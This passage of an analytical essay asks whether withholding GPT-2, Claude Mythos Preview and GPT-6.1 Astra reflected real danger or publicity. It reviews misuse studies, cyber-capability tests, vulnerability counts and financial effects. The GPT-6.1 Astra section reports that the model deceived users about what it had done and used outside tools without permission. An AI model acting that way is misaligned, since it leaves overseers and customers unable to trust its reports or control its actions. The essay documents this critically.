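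Such tests affect the secrecy charge even less. A company has as much commercial reason to hide a dangerous model from its rivals as a harmless one, so proof that a model is dangerous does not clear the company. Proof that a model is harmless counts against the company only if it keeps the model closed after learning this. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months without clear signs of misuse, as an honest developer would have done.

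The claims about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview also need different kinds of evidence. OpenAI warned in 2019 about what people might do with fluent text, so researchers looked for misuse and measured how readers reacted. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and testers could check both skills directly.

### Watching for misuse of GPT-2

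During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored online forums for people who planned to misuse the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* divides potential abusers by skill. Some are curious or ideologically driven, some can program well enough to build a spam tool, and a few belong to well-funded teams, such as those working for governments. OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had misused it or had written code or instructions for doing so. In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

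OpenAI published that finding on the day it released the full model, so its monitoring could cover only the smaller versions and whatever copies other groups had built. OpenAI would have seen no serious misuse of the full model whether withholding it had prevented misuse or the model was harmless, so the finding doesn't show whether the precaution was necessary. Government teams also rarely discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

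The finding counts against the alarming version of the claim in headlines. By November, the 355-million-parameter model had been public for about six months and the 774-million-parameter model for more than two months. If text of roughly that quality had been enough to flood the internet with convincing lies, OpenAI should have noticed some attempts. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such programs wrote more reliably and coherently.

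### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested whether GPT-2 could deceive readers. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of one group in the Cornell research judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

The researchers had a person choose which GPT-2 samples to show readers, to imitate a disinformation team that would throw away bad drafts. The result therefore fairly measures what a propagandist could do with GPT-2's help, but overstates what the program could do alone. That difference matters because OpenAI had warned about deceptive text "at scale", and a person who must check every article can produce far fewer than a program working alone.

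Another Cornell survey compared three sizes of the model, with 200 readers for each. They rated the credibility of the text out of 10:

| Version of GPT-2 | Credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion (full model) | 6.91 | 0.19 |

OpenAI gave the small final gain as a reason to release the full model. This was sensible, since anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version, released in August, and the full model would add little to what a forger could do. But it also means that the last stage of withholding held back an improvement of less than a fifth of a point. The August version had brought the larger gain.

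*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports the full results of three experiments. The experiments found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, and that readers' party loyalty affected how credible they found a story. But reading the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy.

So GPT-2's articles could mislead people about who had written them without changing their views on the subject. This weakens the fear that machine-written news would sway the public, but not the fear of astroturfing, which depends on the number of comments rather than on persuading readers.

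OpenAI had an interest in this research. Brundage worked there, and the company had given the Cornell researchers early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds, and she and her colleagues published their data and code so that others could repeat the analysis. Not all the results supported OpenAI's warning, since the finding about foreign policy views made GPT-2 look less dangerous.

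The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied a narrower threat by fine-tuning GPT-2 on writings from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models produced propaganda for each. The experiment showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to try it. A group with enough propaganda to train a model already has people who can write it, so the model would mainly help it produce more.

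### Grover and the problem of detection

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built to study machine-written disinformation. Its largest version had the same design and number of parameters as the full GPT-2, but the researchers trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Users could give it a headline, a publication, a date and an author, and it would write an article to match. GPT-2 offered no comparable control, so Grover was closer to the tool a propagandist would want.

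Paid online workers rated articles for style, sense and overall trustworthiness. The articles were real news, propaganda from known propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of each, written from the same headlines and other details. Three people rated each article, and there were 100 articles of each of the four kinds. On a scale from 1 to 3, Grover's propaganda scored 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for propaganda written by humans. Grover's imitations of real news scored lower than the originals.

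The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends largely on style. Grover had learned to write like a newspaper, which many propaganda sites don't do. The experiment did not measure whether anyone believed the claims in the articles, so it doesn't prove that machine-written propaganda is more convincing than the human kind, though people often cite it as proof. Grover's propaganda was also slightly less consistent with its own headline, date and author, scoring 2.64 out of 3 against 2.85 for the human articles.

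OpenAI said in August 2019 that results like these, together with Cornell's, made it more cautious about releasing language models. Zellers and colleagues instead concluded that researchers should publish strong text generators because defenders need them. When they trained several programs to detect Grover's articles, a version of Grover itself was right 92% of the time, and the best of the others only 73%. Their study therefore supports both OpenAI's warning that such text could deceive people and the critics' argument that withholding models would make the problem worse.

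But even 92% accuracy is too low for most purposes. OpenAI built a detector for the full GPT-2 that was right about 95% of the time, and judged that nobody should rely on it alone. Suppose a website receives 10,000 comments, 100 of them written by machines, and the detector is right about 95% of both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine-written comments, but it will also wrongly flag 495 written by people, so more than five in six of the comments it flags will be genuine. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and found that its detectors did worse on text from larger models and from fine-tuned ones.

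This supports the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous more strongly than the search for misuse does. OpenAI had worried, correctly, that the model's fluent text would be cheap to produce and hard to recognise as machine-written. But OpenAI lacked evidence that people would do much damage with GPT-2.

### Later influence operations

That evidence came with better models. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI to write articles. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Brundage and his co-authors had predicted much the same in 2018.

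A chatbot can also argue with each reader individually, which GPT-2 could not do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. The way developers trained and instructed the models affected their persuasiveness more than size did, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. OpenAI had released GPT-2 from the smallest version to the largest, assuming that larger versions were riskier, but size now seems a poor guide to the danger, at least for persuasion.

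Both studies concern models much more capable than GPT-2, so neither shows that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. They are consistent with Clark's later view that OpenAI had named the right harms but expected them too soon. This makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the dangers for publicity, since it would have had to guess well. But OpenAI could still have chosen plausible dangers and exaggerated how close they were.

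### Outside tests of Mythos Preview

Researchers could measure the danger of Mythos Preview more directly, because a model either breaks into a test system or fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests instead of relying on Anthropic's results, and published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Some tests were separate puzzles in which a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network where an intruder needed 32 steps to take full control, a task it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged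 16.

Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. A later version, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners, completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

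These networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's. They had no defenders and lacked many of the usual security tools, and the tests did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. This supports Anthropic's warning for the many organisations with poor security, but not for the best-protected ones.

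In June 2026, Epoch AI examined whether Mythos Preview was a larger advance in hacking skill than earlier models had been. It built a single index from about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measured how well a model could exploit a flaw. Scores on this index had risen steadily since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

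The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI also took some of the results from developers' own reports. Anthropic created one of the four groups of tests that contributed most to the lead, though the UK institute created another. Even so, Epoch AI judged that the model was clearly a major advance in exploiting flaws.

It also found a reason why informed people had disagreed. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the first comparisons used the earlier version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Critics who saw no advantage over GPT-5.5 had read the results correctly, but those results did not show the capabilities of the model Anthropic had withheld.

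A model can also be dangerous without being ahead of the trend, in which case the charge of hype would be wrong. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi did not think Mythos Preview had broken the trend, after allowing for its greater size and the time that had passed. He still supported Glasswing because he thought steady progress had now reached a level of hacking skill that was "quite scary".

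### Finding flaws

Anthropic's other claim, that Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws, has less support. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected it outright. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims until people treated them as common knowledge.

The number of serious software flaws on public record has risen sharply, but better AI models may not be the only reason. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, recorded in CVE, the standard catalogue of publicly known software flaws. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits were paying for much of the search, and OpenAI had begun a similar programme. An older model might have found many of the same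 flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI also warned that CVE records leave out flaws that organisations have found but not yet made public.

Glasswing partners gave favourable but different accounts. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, although it had not discovered any new type of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models had done a year's worth of testing in less than three weeks, but this praise covered a whole generation of models, including OpenAI's.

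The software tool curl was a harder test because people had already checked its code very thoroughly, with the help of several AI scanners. Of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security problem of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding security problems than the earlier tools.

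Curl is useful evidence because it comes close to separating the model's skill from the amount of searching. Others had already searched curl hard with AI, and Mythos Preview added little. But one program cannot settle the question, especially one with so few flaws left to find.

AISLE, a start-up that also searches for software flaws, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's skill. Anyone can download and run such models, so withholding Mythos Preview would have protected very little if they could do the same work.

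However, recognising a flaw in a piece of code that a tester has already picked out is easier than finding it among the millions of lines in an operating system. A model that called all code faulty would also recognise every flaw, so a fair test must include sound code and count false alarms. AISLE's result also doesn't cover exploiting flaws, where the evidence for Mythos Preview's advantage is strongest.

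Small models can make up for some of this because they are cheap to run. Epoch AI pointed out that the search for flaws can be divided up, so many weak models might cover the same code as one strong model. People would still have more false alarms to sort through. Mythos Preview reduced that work because it could often show that a flaw was real by writing an exploit for it. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

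Some commentators remained undecided, including Wiblin, who put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a response to people who thought his explainer video had been too alarmed. Much of the disagreement disappears once people separate finding flaws from exploiting them. Anthropic was right about the model's ability to exploit flaws but probably overstated its ability to find them. Critics who call the claims publicity have better evidence on finding flaws than on exploiting them.

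### From thousands of findings to hundreds of repairs

Anthropic said that by 22 May 2026 it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't check most of them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that only Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects are publicly measurable. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, the repair doesn't appear in the public figures.

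For the open-source part, Anthropic keeps a public dashboard. Openwall (2026) preserved its first figures, from May, and Anthropic (2026) published the later ones in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

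By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Most of the reviewed findings were therefore real bugs, but they were not necessarily all new or important, because Anthropic counts a bug as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Anthropic had also reported 3,225 flaws to maintainers without this outside review.

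The security company VulnCheck presented the same project much less favourably in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted just 217 findings marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported this as the number of flaws fixed through the project, although Anthropic's own total was 629.

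VulnCheck counted entries in Anthropic's ledger, which lists findings one by one, while the 629 comes from the summary on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not checked it enough. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and found some of it valid and some based on a misreading.

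The percentage fixed also depends heavily on which total is used. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidate flaws, while 629 is 12% of the flaws that maintainers had heard about. The 12% figure is the fairer measure of how maintainers responded, because they can't fix flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported. The 0.6% figure shows how far Anthropic had fallen behind in handling its models' findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that the company didn't have enough people to check them.

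Schneier thought the low number of repairs was odd and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws private, but as a partial check it publishes a hash for each finding in the ledger, a short code calculated from the full description. When Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, so until the description is released, outsiders depend on Anthropic and the firms it hired.

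The critics' best evidence of exaggeration is Garrity's comparison of severity ratings. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic had used Claude's ratings in a project whose main public claim was about thousands of serious flaws. If the ten thousand flaws it announced in May were reduced in the same proportion, about 5,600 would remain. This estimate is rough because partners' findings may differ from those in open-source software.

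Even 5,600 serious flaws would be a great many. The inflated ratings also don't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Garrity thought the model had probably made a generic judgement without instructions from someone who knew how to rate severity. He could compare the two sets of ratings because Anthropic had published both. Still, Anthropic had good reason to check the ratings before it advertised the total.

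Maintainers also received reports that were not worth their time. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of its totals fell between October and November, mainly because it found that many of its reports were duplicates. Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects left more of the checking to maintainers, according to VulnCheck, and curl's maintainers refused to accept 19 of 34 published reports as security flaws. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, but others can check the maintainers' rejections.

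Others had already found some of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck described a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases weaken the idea that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws. They also support Anthropic's argument that others would soon have similar abilities, which was its reason for hurrying.

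The small number of repairs weakens the case for withholding the model, but not the claim that it was dangerous. If maintainers patched only one reported flaw in eight in the first seven months, defenders gained less from their head start than Anthropic had hoped. But a real flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and a long list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

The lack of a disaster does not show that the warning was false either. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two of those flaws, but most attackers could not use Mythos Preview, and some of the flaws were fixed before anyone could exploit them. GPT-5.5 is a better example for sceptics, because its launch did not set off a wave of catastrophic attacks. The comparison would be stronger if GPT-5.5 had matched the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic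 withheld. Fable 5 is no better a test, because any lack of serious attacks with it could be due to its safeguards rather than the model's limits.

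## What withholding cost and earned the companies

A developer that withholds a model loses the revenue it would have earned by releasing it. That amount is always a guess, even when the company publishes what it did earn. The gains from withholding are also uncertain, because an impressive model attracts reporters and customers even if its developer releases it on the first day. Defenders of withholding usually cite the lost sales and critics cite the headlines, but neither is strong evidence without an estimate of what would have happened if the developer had released the model.

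### GPT-2

OpenAI had no product in February 2019, when it withheld GPT-2. It would otherwise have given the weights away, as was customary in the field, so withholding them cost it no revenue. The training bill wasn't a cost of withholding either, because OpenAI had already paid it and would not have recovered the money by publishing the model.

OpenAI lost goodwill among researchers, some of whom it might have wanted to hire. Its staff also spent time working on agreements with partners, watching forums for misuse and building a detector. The lost goodwill and staff time are hard to express in money.

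The evidence for what OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-2 is mostly a handful of alarming headlines from February and November. The staged release also gave reporters four occasions to write about GPT-2. But its writing amazed the laypeople Howard spoke to, so the model would probably have made the news even if OpenAI had published everything at once. Nobody seems to have measured the extra attention, which would require comparing the number of articles about GPT-2 with the number about an equally fluent model that its developer simply released.

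It is also unclear whether the attention earned OpenAI any money. Microsoft invested $1 billion five months later, but a company investing that much could examine OpenAI's work for itself. OpenAI gave up little by withholding GPT-2, so the decision is weak evidence that it was sincere. The decision is not evidence of insincerity, since a sincere developer would also have given up little.

### Mythos Preview

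Anthropic had much more to lose in April 2026. It restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April and put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. For the nine weeks in between, most customers could not buy a model of this class.

The company's accounts give some idea of how much this hurt. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion from July to September, up about 47% from the previous quarter, when it had grown by about 144%. The earlier figures in this table are rough because they are calculated backwards from those percentages. The second quarter includes only about three days of general sales because a government order took Anthropic's best models off the market on 12 June.

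| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Rise on previous quarter | Mythos-class model on general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | about $4.7 billion | – | No |
| April–June | about $11.6 billion | about $6.8 billion | About three days |
| July–September | $17 billion | about $5.4 billion | From 1 July |

Anthropic's revenue thus rose more in the quarter when hardly anyone could buy a model of this class than in the quarter when anyone could. Demand for its older models was growing quickly, and the company might have earned even more if it had also sold Mythos Preview. But any lost revenue was too small to show in the total.

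A shortage of chips would make the loss smaller still. To use invented numbers, if every chip is already earning $3 an hour running an older model and could earn $4 running Mythos Preview, withholding Mythos Preview costs $1 an hour per chip instead of $4. Anthropic could have rented more chips, but perhaps only at a high price. It made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If serving Mythos Preview widely in the spring would have required similar contracts, Anthropic gave up much less profit than revenue by withholding it.

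The subsidies for partners are easier to measure. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, less than 1% of its second-quarter revenue. The $100 million is the value of the credits at Anthropic's own prices, not its cost of providing the service. At the prices Anthropic charged for Fable 5 in June, the same number of tokens would have cost customers $40 million. Anthropic bore the full cost of the $4 million it donated to open-source security groups.

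In return, Anthropic got partners who were due to start paying after the preview, a security product built on what it had learned, and a lot of publicity, whose monetary value nobody has estimated.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledged that a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire. He wrote that the company had recruited thousands of candidates and that many had joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect on customers and the media. He meant this as a defence of Anthropic's strategy of making safety competitive.

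The effect may be smaller than Amodei thinks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that applicants to Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices affected their decision to apply. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz judged that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

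Investor interest is the hardest gain to trace. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public around the start of June, less than two months after it announced Mythos Preview, and completed the offering in November. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it raised $81 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. Publicity from the spring may have contributed, but by November investors also knew that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than tripled since the start of the year, which would have attracted them on its own.

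### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's order as part of a de facto licensing system, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

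The order cost Anthropic 19 days of sales of its newest models, although customers could presumably still use older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8. This loss does not count as a sacrifice for safety, because Anthropic would have had to obey the order even if it had invented the danger for publicity.

If Anthropic expected in April that its warning would lead the government to restrict its products, it accepted that risk by issuing the warning. A company interested only in sales would more likely have kept quiet, or at least described the danger less vividly. The strength of this argument depends on how likely government intervention seemed at the time. There was little sign of it on 7 April. By the end of the month, the White House was resisting Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access, so the company had some reason to expect trouble when it launched Fable 5 in June.

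But by June the risk came from both selling the model and warning about it. A company that foresaw government action and wanted above all to avoid it could have delayed the launch. Anthropic may have gone ahead because it was confident in its safeguards, was eager for revenue, or misjudged what the government would do.

The order put Anthropic at a disadvantage for those 19 days. Anthropic had to remove models it was already selling, while OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6, which it was about to release. These events therefore fit poorly with an old argument against established firms that ask for regulation. According to that argument, regulation can help the company that provokes it if the same rules slow its competitors.

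### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, days or weeks before its planned release. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Reuters repeated it the same day. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

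OpenAI probably lost only a modest amount of sales by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two related models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers who wanted a new OpenAI model had three to choose from. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap lasted only a month or two. However, Gangwar reports that people expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement at working without human assistance, which is what companies buying AI agents pay for.

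The faults Jain described fit poorly with the accusation that companies withhold models for publicity. Customers can use a model's hacking skill to test their own systems, but they have no use for its dishonesty. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts needs accurate reports of what the agent has done, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at providing them than the model already on sale. The news could also make customers wonder whether OpenAI's other models have similar faults. Gangwar's headline description of the model as having "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission" was bad publicity for OpenAI.

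OpenAI may still have gained from cancelling the launch, because doing so can make a developer look responsible after what Zeff describes as a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue throughout the industry. OpenAI did not announce the decision before the newspaper reported it, but it confirmed the story and Jain gave an interview. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users. Jain also compared the model unfavourably with its predecessor, which implied that the one customers could already buy was more trustworthy.

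Ordinary quality control explains OpenAI's decision to withhold the agent at least as well as publicity does. A car maker that finds faulty brakes before a launch will delay the car, if only to avoid lawsuits and recalls. OpenAI had similar reasons, since the agent might misuse its customers' accounts. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI believed the test results, but weaker evidence that it would give up money to protect people who are not its customers.

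### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

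As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Neither measure is withholding in the usual sense, since the first concerns a model that does not exist yet and the second restricts only Anthropic's own researchers. Both still raise the same question of whether the company gave up anything valuable.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might speed up its own development, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the six-week training delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and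 the training run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn.

The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply again to every new model:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
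| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposed as law | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their result does not independently confirm Lifland's, because they used the same model of AI progress as Lifland. Lifland also describes the waiting-period estimates as highly uncertain.

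These figures are estimates of what the public gains, which may differ greatly from what Anthropic loses. If competitors carry on at full speed, a six-week delay could end Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. Amodei could then be right that the delay is very substantial for a company in a race, even if the forecasters are right that it achieves little. But if Anthropic's own research has hardly slowed, the company has lost much less than six weeks of progress.

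The loss also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done in those weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. If so, the delay cost Anthropic almost nothing. The chips it would have used for pretraining can also do other work, such as serving customers.

Moving staff to safety and security work takes them away from building the next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Some of this work has commercial value, since customers want reliable models and Anthropic wants to keep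 its weights from thieves, but the company gives up more by moving staff than by leaving a slot in its training schedule idle.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and the shares went up. It had already sold the new shares, so the announcement could not have raised the price it received for them. A suspicious investor might reply that the buyers had already paid and would bear most of the loss if the delay proved expensive.

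Anthropic's shares closed up 15.86%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). They ended the day at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's market value, according to the Korean report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). If even a hundredth of that increase was due to the delay, the announcement was worth $1.9 billion to shareholders, 19 times the maximum value of the Glasswing credits. That gain went to whoever held the shares, presumably including Anthropic's founders and many of its staff, rather than to the company itself.

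It is hard to say whether the delay caused even a hundredth of the rise. Anthropic's shares had also climbed steeply on the previous trading day, before the announcement, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported:

| Trading day | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite index | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 November | +10.98% | +2.31% | 8.7 |
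| Monday 30 November, delay announced | +15.86% | +1.45% | 14.4 |

The shares could evidently beat the market by almost nine points without any news of a delay. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) described a general recovery in AI stocks after a sell-off in which Anthropic had fallen below its offer price of $83. Some investors may have bought simply because they thought the shares were cheap. The timing also suggests other causes, since investors usually react to a headline within minutes. Nolan put the rise at roughly 7% when the market opened, after the announcement, so more than half of the day's gain came later.

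A much bigger story about Anthropic was also circulating that day. 樊 (2026), in *AI交易复苏*, a Chinese market report, mentioned reports that the company would soon announce that it had broken ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Nolan described similar rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed and some experts thought overblown. Security companies' shares also rose sharply, with Palo Alto Networks up about 10%, which fits a scare about encryption better than a delay in training. 정 mentioned the encryption story but attributed Anthropic's gain to greater trust in the company and to bargain-hunting.

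The price shows that any alarm investors felt about the delay did not outweigh everything else. They may have expected the delay to cost little, or they may have valued the lower risk of an accident or a theft. Their reaction is weak evidence of Amodei's motive, because he had to decide before he knew how they would react.

### What a proper test would need

Economists use event studies to measure how news affects a company's share price. They estimate from months of earlier trading how the shares normally move with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual movement on the day of the news to get the abnormal return. To test whether withholding pays, a researcher would compare abnormal returns for many withholding announcements with those for ordinary launches of similarly capable models. The researcher would have to choose the announcements before looking at the prices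 and leave out days with other important news.

No event study of withheld models seems to exist, and the main cases don't allow one. OpenAI was a non-profit without shares when it withheld GPT-2, and Anthropic was still private when it restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before 30 November 2026, far too few to show how they normally moved, and the encryption rumours would make that day unusable anyway.

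Even a long price history would not fully isolate the effect of withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the model's abilities and restricted access to it in the same announcement, so a rise in the shares could have reflected either. The effect would be easier to isolate if investors already knew how good a model was before the developer decided to withhold it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to this, because OpenAI had already planned to launch the model.

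As a partial substitute for share prices, researchers could compare press coverage, new subscriptions or job applications in the weeks after each type of announcement. To test Amodei's claim about recruitment, they could anonymously survey candidates who had accepted or refused a job about what influenced them. Anthropic may soon provide another date for an event study, since it has said it could extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

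## What insiders said and did out of public view

What employees said privately to each other, or anonymously to a researcher, is usually better evidence of what they believed than press statements, which companies write for their effect on readers. For GPT-2, the best such source is the thesis by Shevlane, who interviewed OpenAI staff while the episode was still recent.

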